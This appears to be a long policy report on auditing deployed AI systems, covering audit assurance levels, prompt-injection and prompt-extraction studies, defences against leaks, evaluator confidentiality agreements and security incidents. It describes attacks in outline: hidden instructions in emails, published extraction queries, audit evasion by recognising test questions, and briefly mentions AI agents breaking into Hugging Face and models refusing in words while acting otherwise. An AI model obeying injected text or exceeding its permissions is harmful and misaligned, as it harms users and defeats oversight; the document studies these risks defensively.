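An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors have black-box access plus some extras, such as the ability to switch filters off, and they take much of what the company tells them on trust. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They can't tell whether the company's staff do what its documents describe.

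An AAL-2 audit takes months and adds grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that set out to deceive them could probably succeed.

An AAL-3 audit runs for years and should catch most concealment. Auditors have white-box access, monitor continuously and have the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 is meant to catch even a well-funded cheat, through measures such as hardware checks and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms-control treaty.

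They estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", where a company enables a new tool or loosens a filter and the audit no longer describes the product. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a test copy for a month and still have to trust the company that customers use the same configuration.

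### Four claims about a refund agent

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service agent on a model rented from a developer. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payment tool. Its system prompt includes a rule against refunding more than $200 on any order without a manager's approval.

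The shop's first claim is that the agent keeps to the refund limit. To check whether it has kept to it so far, an auditor needs the complete record of refunds and approvals, ideally compared with the payment company's own record. The auditor doesn't need the prompt or the model, as O'Neil would expect. Chatting with the agent would not be enough, because a model can refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call.

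To check whether the agent will keep to the limit in future, the auditor could run a copy of it with a dummy payment system and watch the tool calls. If the agent stays within the limit in all of *n* independent test conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 conversations. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would make ten bad refunds a day. The estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

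Reading the payment tool's code might show faster whether the limit holds. If the code rejects any unapproved refund that would take an order's total refunds above $200, the limit holds whatever the model does, provided the live tool runs the same code and the agent has no other way to pay. If the code checks each refund separately, the agent could send $150 twice for the same order. If the limit appears only in the system prompt, no code enforces it, and the auditor has to rely on testing.

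The shop also claims that the agent resists instructions hidden in emails, such as a line of invisible text saying that a manager has approved a $5,000 refund. To test this claim, an evaluator must at least be able to run the whole configuration, send it emails by the normal route and see its tool calls. Access to the model alone isn't enough, because the scaffold determines how an email reaches the model and whether a filter checks it first.

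An ordinary customer could disprove the claim that the agent resists attacks by sending one successful malicious email. To support the claim, an auditor has to make many attempts, adapting each attack to the result of the last. Reading the prompt and the scaffold makes those attacks stronger and saves time. Access to gradients would help too, but the auditor can partly do without it because, as Casper and colleagues note, some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from attacks developed on open ones. If none of the attacks succeeds, the auditor can say that the agent resisted these attacks, but not that it would resist all others.

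The shop can't provide the access needed to check a claim that the agent has no concealed ability, because that claim is about the developer's model. The auditor would need at least to fine-tune the model and test a version with fewer safeguards, and probably to examine its activations if it might recognise tests. Che and colleagues' results show how much an auditor could miss with prompts alone. Even with all of this access, the auditor could say only that these methods found nothing. The shop might do better to claim that the agent can't do serious harm with the tools it has, which an auditor can check largely by reading the tools' permissions and testing that they hold.

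Finally, the shop claims that the system prompt it showed the auditor is the one in use. The auditor can't confirm this by reading the prompt, since the shop could be using a different one. The auditor can compare the public agent with a copy that runs the declared prompt. If the two behave very differently, something is probably wrong, but similar behaviour doesn't prove that the prompts match, because an extra line in the real prompt might matter only for rare requests.

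*KBF* (2026), a study of black-box tests that try to identify the model behind an interface, warns that a provider could recognise a fixed set of test questions and forward them to the genuine model. A dishonest shop could similarly recognise an auditor's questions and use its declared prompt only for those.

The auditor therefore needs evidence from the live system, such as a sample of the requests it sends to the model. The auditor, not the shop, should choose the sample. An auditor with employee-like access might be able to collect this evidence directly. If the scaffold builds a different prompt for each customer, there is no single prompt to check, so the auditor also needs the code that assembles the prompts.

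## How often system prompts leak to ordinary users

Users can sometimes get a deployed AI system to reveal its hidden system prompt through the normal interface, a technique called prompt extraction. Evaluators can try this too if the company won't give them the prompt. If extraction usually works, a company that withholds its prompt from evaluators who would agree to keep it confidential is still leaving it available to users who have made no such agreement.

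### A test of 1,200 applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract prompts on six commercial platforms where outside developers publish AI applications: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and one each from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose 200 applications from each platform, varying in popularity, function and category. Most applications on the GPT Store and Poe are little more than a system prompt on top of a model. The other four platforms let developers add tools and multi-step workflows.

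The researchers had no inside access. They collected extraction queries that security communities had published and used a program to send each query to each application ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When they could reach an application's developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least 7 of the 10 answers were consistent in content and two researchers, reviewing the logs separately, agreed.

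By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate was 81% on the best platform and 93.5% on the worst. That gap is too large to be chance, but Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms, so a deployer can't use the results to pick a safer one.

The 89% is the share of applications that leaked when researchers tried. Nobody knows how many of these prompts had already leaked to someone else, and most users never try. The sample also leaves out products that companies run on their own sites, such as a bank's assistant, which may be better defended. But a determined attacker could probably do better than the researchers, because the attacker could write new queries for a particular target and would need the prompt to appear only once, whereas the researchers required it to appear seven times in ten.

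About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts against disclosure, and some prompts were labeled confidential. These instructions often fail, but the figure doesn't show how much they help. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had similar instructions, and those prompts are still hidden.

All six platforms acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it, and Alibaba and Baidu rated it a medium-severity vulnerability. The researchers also contacted 368 developers. Many of those who replied were surprised because they had expected their prompts to stay private.

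### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt included the application's main task and operating rules, which Yang and colleagues consider enough for someone to clone the application. Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters, appeared in only 5.1% of cases, material from private knowledge bases in 4.7%, and developers' personal details, including some home addresses, in 2.9%.

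Another 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords for online services. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, and cancelled it after the researchers got in touch. A further 0.8%, mostly on one platform, revealed rules for resisting attacks.

The 5.1% is a share of the leaking applications, many of which may have had no workflow to reveal, so it is not the rate at which tools leak. It comes to about 54 applications. If 60 of the applications had workflow details in their prompts, 54 leaks would be a rate of 90%, but if 600 did, the rate would be 9%. The study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

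The figure says even less about scaffolds, because their code isn't in the text that the model reads.

### Whether a repeated answer is the real prompt

A model asked for its system prompt may make one up. The 7-in-10 check helps because invented prompts tend to change from one attempt to the next. But if the settings allow little randomness, a model will repeat an invented prompt as consistently as a real one. The check also required only similar meaning, not identical words, and ten invented prompts for a travel planner would probably have a lot in common.

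One defence that Yang and colleagues tested puts a fake prompt alongside the real one. Two reviewers reading the logs would have trouble telling which prompt the model had repeated, so they could also count the fake one as a leak.

Some of the leaks have better support. A model is very unlikely to guess a working API key, and a developer wouldn't cancel a key that belonged to someone else. Getting the same long text word for word from several different queries would also be good evidence. The total of 1,064 combines cases that developers confirmed with cases that rest on consistency alone, so readers can't weigh the two separately. But the broad finding would hold even if a quarter of the 1,064 were made up, because two-thirds of the applications would still have leaked.

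Extracting the same text repeatedly is much weaker evidence that a prompt is complete than that it is genuine, because a model that leaves out a paragraph once may leave it out every time. The omission hardly matters to someone who wants to copy the application, but an auditor may need the missing paragraph.

### Defences and what they cost

Yang and colleagues also tested defences, using 50 system prompts from public collections and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10, both for how much of the prompt the attacks revealed and for how useful the answers to ordinary questions were. These are the scores for Llama 3.1:

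| Defence | How it works | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Tells the model not to disclose the prompt | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Four prompt-wording methods | Add decoys, filler or further instructions | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks answers for signs of a leak | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt's text with trained numbers | 1.1 | 5.3 |
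| SysVec | Replaces the text with numbers added inside the model | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| AREA | Keeps the text and adds trained numbers after the instruction | 1.4 | 7.1 |

Rewording the prompt reduces usefulness only slightly but doesn't protect much. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, cutting the leakage score to about 2.5, but usefulness fell to between 4.0 and 4.5. It flags answers with unusual statistics as leaks, and answers from realistic applications vary so much that it often flagged ordinary ones.

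PromptObfuscation and SysVec protect well because they leave no text for the model to repeat. But they learn the prompt's effects from a limited set of examples, so they lose some of what a complicated prompt does. In a trial with three agents, PromptObfuscation worked for one that mainly had to keep up a persona, but it substantially damaged one with many rules and was unreliable on one that searched documents. Few deployers of medical or financial products would accept such results.

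Yang and colleagues, who designed AREA, found that in successful attacks the model gave little weight to the instruction against disclosure and much more to the attacker's query, starting with the first fragment of its answer. AREA shifts the weight back by adding a short sequence of trained numbers directly to the model's input. Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end chip. Because the numbers bypass ordinary text, the method suits a company that hosts the model better than one that rents it, although the researchers converted them into text for their trial with agents.

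The AREA defence held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. In the hardest test, the attacker revised its queries over 90 rounds and kept whichever came closest to the real prompt. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison without already having the prompt. Even then, most of what leaked was paraphrase. AREA's designers reported these results themselves, and they describe the defence as a mitigation, not a complete solution.

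An attacker can also spread an attempt to extract the system prompt over many harmless-looking questions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, designed a filter called AdvGuard to catch such attempts. It needs no access to the system prompt or the model's answers.

AdvGuard first scores each query alone and blocks the obvious attempts. It then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Ordinary questions mostly stay unlinked, while repeated extraction attempts tend to form a growing cluster. Once a cluster has at least 30 queries and a statistical test marks it as an outlier, a second classifier examines the pattern of links. If that classifier finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

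Nayan and colleagues tested the AdvGuard filter on a mix of one attack query to every nine ordinary ones. It caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries, depending on the attack and the ordinary traffic, and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Against an attack run by an AI agent, it caught at least 94%, while Meta's PromptGuard, which classifies each query separately, caught about 35%. The researchers also tested AdvGuard on four open models against two attack programs that adapted to the models' replies. It reduced the programs' exact-match scores, where 1 means recovering every prompt word for word, from between 0.73 and 0.95 without a defence to at most 0.01. The filter added about 33 milliseconds per query.

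In real products, presumably far fewer than one query in ten is an attack, which makes false alarms more of a problem. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other queries would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

AdvGuard can also miss attacks in very short sessions. Nayan and colleagues left out attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, arguing plausibly that such attackers would need many more queries. But Yang and colleagues used single messages that anyone could copy. Only AdvGuard's first stage would help against those, because the second needs 30 related queries.

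The two studies disagree about PromptKeeper. Nayan and colleagues found it among the strongest defences against leaks, while Yang and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 it was barely better than a simple instruction. They used different attacks and mostly different models, so it makes sense for a deployer to test any defence on its own product.

Defences of this kind could also hinder evaluators, because safety testers often send long runs of similar questions, which a filter that searches for clusters might flag as extraction. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on maths problems, film reviews and everyday conversations, but not on an evaluator's traffic. A company that uses such a filter should probably exempt its evaluators' accounts, unless the filter is part of the test.

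### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical could have resolved whether prompt extraction is theft. OpenEvidence alleged dozens of attacks and accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a very different account. It describes a single 15-minute chat by the company's chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor who had no American provider number to enter. OpenEvidence had not alleged that he obtained any part of the prompt, and its complaint left out the chatbot's replies. According to Pathway Medical, the replies all said in some form that the question was outside the product's scope. OpenEvidence had also not shown its prompt to the court, even under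 seal, and its own staff had used invalid provider numbers to try Pathway's product.

These are one side's arguments, and the court never ruled on them. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 but kept the right to bring the claims again. It had filed two similar suits against other competitors. It settled with Veracity Health that autumn (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). It settled the last suit, against Pathway's new owner, Doximity, in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). None of the three suits ended in a judgment on whether extracting a prompt breaks trade-secret law.

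If Pathway's account is right, the attempt to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt failed. This suggests that some products can resist extraction, though one doctor trying for 15 minutes is a weak test.

Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* suggests that the reverse-engineering defence might well have defeated the trade-secret claim. But OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud, breach of its terms of use, circumvention of technical protections and unfair competition. An evaluator who extracts a prompt to publish a critical report could face some of the same claims, and would have to pay to defend against them even if they were weak.

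### What secrecy towards evaluators protects

If nearly nine in ten prompts leak to people using published queries, withholding them from evaluators protects very little. This argument is strong for platforms like the six that Yang and colleagues tested. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement adds almost nothing to the risk that the public interface already creates. Withholding these prompts also hinders audits more than it prevents copying, because an evaluator needs the exact and complete text, while a copier can use a rough version.

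A company whose prompt has not yet leaked might object that each extra copy makes a leak more likely. This is a fair objection if the product is well defended, but the company should be able to show that it has tested its defences, because telling the model not to reveal its prompt is not enough to protect it.

Companies also worry that a leaked prompt could lead to worse attacks, and sometimes it could. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed weakness in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected tool and take sensitive files. But those attackers would get the prompt from the product, not from an evaluator, and the company needs to protect the tool whether or not it shows anyone the prompt.

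The argument is weak for most of the rest of the configuration. Scaffold code does leak, through accidents like Anthropic's or through insiders, but ordinary users can't get it by asking the model. They can't get the thresholds of a filter that runs as a separate program that way either. The few leaked prompts that contained rules for resisting attacks show only that some developers put such rules where the model can read them.

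Private tools can leak in part. The model reads their names and descriptions, so users can sometimes extract these, as Willison did from Claude. Users can't reach the code and data behind a tool unless the prompt also contains a key. It would therefore make sense for a company to share the prompt and tool descriptions with evaluators fairly freely (some companies already publish their prompts) and to put stricter conditions on code, thresholds and private data.

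### Auditing from an extracted prompt

Evaluators could extract the prompt themselves instead of negotiating for access, but an extracted prompt would be a poor basis for an audit. They usually couldn't prove that the text was genuine or complete, so a company could dismiss an unwelcome finding by denying that the prompt was real.

Even a genuine leaked prompt may be correct only for one account on one day. An evaluator who pastes it into a bare model still isn't testing the product.

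Relying on extraction would also skew the choice of products, because evaluators would mostly audit those with weak defences, which may differ from the rest in other ways. Evaluators would lose this source of information as defences like AREA spread.

An extracted prompt is more useful as a lead than as proof. Suppose a company gives an evaluator its system prompt, and the public product then outputs an instruction that isn't in that prompt. The model may have invented the instruction, or the company may have supplied an old version or left something out. The evaluator can't tell which from the text alone, but can ask the company about it and request records that would show what happened.

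## Non-disclosure agreements and leaks by people with access

Evaluators who want the exact system prompt, the scaffold's code or a filter's thresholds usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to share what they learn. Companies seldom publish these agreements, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts leave out several clauses that would matter a lot for a confidential configuration.

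### What an agreement covers

An NDA has to define what is confidential. OpenAI defines it broadly, as any information about its business, products or technology that the evaluator gets through the work, plus the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. This covers system prompts, tool settings, scaffold code and the evaluator's transcripts, or records of test runs. Transcripts need care because publishing a full one could leak the system prompt, even if the evaluator keeps the prompt itself secure.

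The definition of confidential information excludes anything that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. If a user extracts a product's prompt and posts it online, the evaluator no longer has to keep that text secret. But confirming that the posted text is genuine would reveal something new, so a careful evaluator would probably still say nothing.

Keeping the terms of a non-disclosure agreement secret is harder to justify, because readers of an evaluator's report need to know what the evaluator couldn't see or say. OpenAI has since relaxed this secrecy for some evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

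The contract also limits what evaluators may do with the information. OpenAI's testers may use it only to perform the service they were hired for, with an exception for noncommercial research that OpenAI approves before publication. Read literally, this could forbid evaluators from applying what they learn to other work. For example, an evaluator might read a company's scaffold, notice a better way to condense long sessions, and add it to the scaffold it uses to test a rival's model. The evaluator hasn't disclosed anything, but it has used confidential information for another purpose. An agreement about configurations should say whether evaluators may reuse general lessons like this one.

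OpenAI's excerpts don't restrict access to named people, but a more recent agreement does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December 2026, in which the nonprofit's staff will work at OpenAI's offices. Each staff member needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A short list of names makes a leak less likely and easier to trace. Requiring approval also lets the company keep out its critics, so the agreement should limit the grounds for refusal. Transluce plans to report which of its access requests OpenAI declined, and evaluators could also report which staff a company rejected.

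OpenAI's excerpts require "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect the information, but they don't specify where the evaluator may store it or when to delete it. For a configuration, I expect both sides would want more detail, including what happens to backups and transcripts. If the evaluator deletes its evidence, it can't defend a finding that the company later disputes. A lawyer or other neutral party could hold a sealed copy.

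The duty of confidence lasts two years from disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. Companies have a good reason for this exception, since a promise that expires could end the secret's legal protection. But because of the exception, the two-year limit may rarely apply to a configuration. The evaluator can't easily tell whether an old system prompt still counts as a trade secret, so a fixed end date for prompts would be clearer.

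The excerpts include no remedies. Under US trade-secret law, a court can order a person to stop using or disclosing a secret and can award damages. A contract can add remedies, such as a sum fixed in advance, or cap what the evaluator might have to pay. Small evaluators have reason to insist on a cap, because one claim from a large AI company could bankrupt them.

An NDA also needs exceptions. OpenAI's testers may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This allows an evaluator to answer a regulator that can compel disclosure, but not to approach one unprompted after finding something alarming. The excerpts contain no whistleblower clause.

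The law fills part of this gap. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but an AI product can behave dangerously without breaking any law. The EU directive's public-interest exception is broader and also covers misconduct and wrongdoing, but an evaluator could hardly be sure in advance that a court would apply it.

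Transluce can also take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. This is better than nothing, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. An agreement could also name a government body that the evaluator may always contact in confidence.

### How METR handles confidential material

A non-disclosure agreement doesn't protect a file that the evaluator stores insecurely. METR describes its own precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (February 2026).

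METR sorts information into six levels, from public information to information restricted to one project. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. METR applies the strictest treatment to information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which company made them. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or see its outputs, and METR staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Each evaluation also has its own private copy of METR's testing code.

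METR's staff log in with a method that resists phishing, and most services accept only approved devices. METR controls which programs can run on its computers and encrypts some sensitive files so that they open only on authorised machines. It collects activity logs in one place and searches them for signs of a break-in. According to METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examined the security of its evaluation platform. A Type 1 audit covers the design of the controls at one point in time, not how well they work over a period.

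Much of METR's policy concerns conversation. Someone who denies having access to one model may let others work out by elimination which one METR has. Calendar entries can also reveal a secret project, because they may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

The policy bars staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no company has a model close to doing some task. This protects secrets, but it also keeps some of the best-informed people from speaking freely about AI.

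METR designed these rules largely around unreleased models, but they would also suit a confidential prompt or scaffold. However, an evaluator running a company's private scaffold would have to protect the test software as well as the results. METR's researchers can discuss METR's own agents openly because those agents are public.

### Ways an evaluator could leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of outside access. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the project. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators.

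An attacker who can't break into an AI company might try an evaluator, which may hold some of the same material and have a much smaller security team. Hurel and colleagues give the example of Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that businesses connected to their Salesforce accounts. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen Drift's access tokens and used them to take large amounts of customer data from those accounts. An attacker could use an evaluator's login in the same way, especially if the account stays open after the project ends.

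People with legitimate access can also misuse it. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is probably the closest precedent for a leak by an evaluator, although it involved a model rather than a configuration.

Evaluators can also carry know-how between companies without copying files, for example by studying one company's scaffold and later advising a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for evaluators working inside the company. A cooling-off period usually makes a person wait before taking related work elsewhere. But if every company imposed long cooling-off periods, the few organisations able to do these evaluations would soon run out of eligible staff.

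Hurel and colleagues suggest both contract terms and practical controls. Those most relevant to configurations are:

| Risk | Contract terms | Practical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins | Prompt notice of a breach; a security check of the evaluator before access | Hardware keys; the fewest permissions the job needs |
| Access that outlasts the job | An end date; a procedure for closing accounts | Logins that expire automatically |
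| Accidental exposure | Notice of incidents; shared security standards | Secure workspaces; staff training |
| Copying of methods | Limits on competing use; a ban on recording outputs to train another model | Access only to what the test requires; reviews of the evaluator's queries |

The paper also rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. Access to a configuration, mainly system prompts and environment settings, gets no rating above "medium", which it receives for helping someone bypass safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins and access that lasts too long. Permission to read a model's internals gets "high" for model theft. This supports the case for sharing prompts more freely than weights.

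The ratings are less helpful for scaffolds. Hurel and colleagues treat accidental exposure as not applicable to "environment and scaffolding", a category that covers tools, network access and filters. Yet Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's scaffold in March 2026. The workshops took place in late 2025, before that leak, and the paper concentrates on frontier models and leaves out those with niche applications. A deployer whose main asset is its scaffold should do its own rating. The ratings are expert judgements rather than rates calculated from incidents, and the paper calls them indicative.

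### The record so far

In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, which it regarded as near misses. The first began in March, weeks after METR had published its precautions. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key, which gave access to public models.

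Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the developer had given METR. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own evaluations use so much computing that heavy use looked normal. The researcher had no access to confidential models or information, so the damage was limited to the credits.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models started probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive data. The hackers tried the faulty connection in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw any private data. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it to METR.

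METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but the incidents show how a careful evaluator can fail. In March the key was on a machine outside METR's systems, where most of its controls didn't apply. In May the sensitive data was in the wrong database, so the strict rules for handling it made little difference. If those records had come from a company's product, they could easily have included its system prompt.

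Contractors make similar mistakes. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report from July 2025 that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The report gave no evidence of malicious use.

None of these cases is a confirmed leak of a deployment configuration by an evaluator. That is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because few have ever had access to a complete configuration. Even if evaluators had completed 30 such projects without a leak, the true risk could still be as high as about 10% per project, by the same 3/*n* rule that applied to the refund agent.

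Leaks may also stay hidden. A competitor who received a stolen scaffold would be unlikely to announce it. If a confidential system prompt appeared online, the company would struggle to tell whether it came from an evaluator or from a user who had extracted it. Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly.

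A company can also leak its own configuration, as Anthropic did with the Claude Code scaffold. That doesn't show that an outside evaluator would be more careful with the same files, because a company's staff handle its configuration every day and so have many more chances to leak it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In the best-known recent dispute over sharing information with an evaluator, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and Sinkewicz (2026) relayed its report in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

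The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that all three denied foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about an OpenAI model to the news site The Information.

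OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't give the specific reasons. OpenAI didn't publicly link the dismissals to METR, but Korbak, one of the researchers, wrote that talking to METR was his job and said the company told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he did so.

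The other two gave different accounts. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI told her that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't removed it even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. If she is right, OpenAI failed to remove unneeded access, a basic task that companies expect of their evaluators.

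Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said. None of these reports accuses METR of passing anything on. An employee can break a company's rules by telling an evaluator too much, even if the evaluator keeps it secret. OpenAI's published definition of confidential information would probably cover such material, because it includes anything the evaluator gets access to in connection with its work.

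The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI didn't end the work, and in November it named METR as one of four organisations that would send evaluators into the company. But employees may have become more cautious. An evaluator often needs someone to explain why a scaffold works as it does, and an engineer who fears dismissal will say as little as possible. Agreements should therefore state which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. A written record of approvals would protect both the employees and the company.

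### What a contract can and cannot do

An NDA is fairly effective against deliberate leaks. An evaluator that sold one company's scaffold would risk a lawsuit and would probably lose access to every other company too. If the evaluator depends on such access, losing it may well be the stronger deterrent. An employee who is about to leave has less to lose, which is a reason to have staff sign NDAs personally.

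Contracts protect less against carelessness and theft. Neither of METR's incidents involved anyone at METR deciding to break a promise. An agreement can still help by requiring security checks before access and prompt notice of a breach. A company that learns of a breach quickly can replace stolen keys or change a filter, though it can't change its scaffold nearly as fast.

Compensation works best when the loss is easy to value. The credits stolen through METR's key were worth about $600,000, but nobody could put as precise a figure on what a competitor gained by reading a scaffold. Even if a court set a figure, a nonprofit evaluator might be unable to pay it. Insurance could cover part of the loss, but it wouldn't make the information secret again.

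If the leak stays small, a signed agreement helps the company sue both the evaluator and a rival who knowingly accepted the material. It is of little use once copies are public, as happened with Claude Code's scaffold.

An NDA therefore seems sufficient for most system prompts and tool descriptions, which users can often extract anyway. For scaffold code and filter thresholds, a company has good reason to want protection beyond a promise. It could let the evaluator read the code but prevent copies from leaving the company's systems.

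### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who can't get an agreement, or won't accept its terms, can test the public product instead. They keep control over what they publish but take on legal risk. Many products' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which a safety test may require. The company can close the researcher's account or sue, as OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical.

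A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024, cited by Hurel and colleagues) proposes that AI companies protect good-faith safety research from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection against suspension matters because a company can end a project immediately by closing a researcher's account, without going to court.

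Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that include liability waivers and safe harbours, along with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. These protections would help invited evaluators too, since an NDA that permits testing doesn't necessarily protect someone who discovers something harmful.

Companies can reasonably object that attackers and competitors would also call themselves researchers. Pathway might have described its chief medical officer's 15-minute chat as research. A safe harbour can reduce this problem by requiring researchers to avoid users' data, report serious flaws privately first and not use what they learn in a competing product. Requiring the company's advance approval would screen out more impostors but also let the company exclude its critics. An independent body, such as a university panel, would be a better judge of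 who qualifies.

The rules should also state whether prompt extraction counts as permitted research. A sensible compromise might let researchers extract a prompt and report the weakness, but not publish the prompt's full text without a strong public-interest reason.

A company's promise to protect evaluators binds only that company. Someone testing a medical assistant may need promises from both the deployer that built it and the developer that supplies the model, since either could cut off access. Neither company can promise that prosecutors won't bring a computer-crime case.

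## Controlled interfaces for testing

A company can let an evaluator test a configuration without handing over the configuration itself. The evaluator sends inputs to a copy on the company's servers and gets the outputs back, while the system prompt, code and filters stay on the servers. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a system through an interface that allows some operations without giving them the underlying assets.

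### From GPT-3 to research interfaces

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed controlled interfaces mainly as a way to prevent misuse of AI. Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers who give away the files can't take them back or control who gets them next, but if they offer the tool through an online service instead, they can require a login, monitor use and withdraw access. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed through a website and an API, an interface that lets programs send requests.

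Shevlane argues that withholding only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive outputs, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text. People who downloaded it couldn't use it until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A redacted configuration has a similar flaw, because the evaluator has to fill the gaps to run it and is then no longer testing the company's product.

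In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to find out what access safety researchers need. They recommended that companies build "research APIs" that offer fine-tuning, output probabilities, training details, families of related models and continued access to old versions. Evaluators often needed only a way to send many inputs automatically, though Bucknall and Trager warned that this might not be enough for models that use tools. Their categories of access all concern the model and leave out the system prompt, tools and scaffold.

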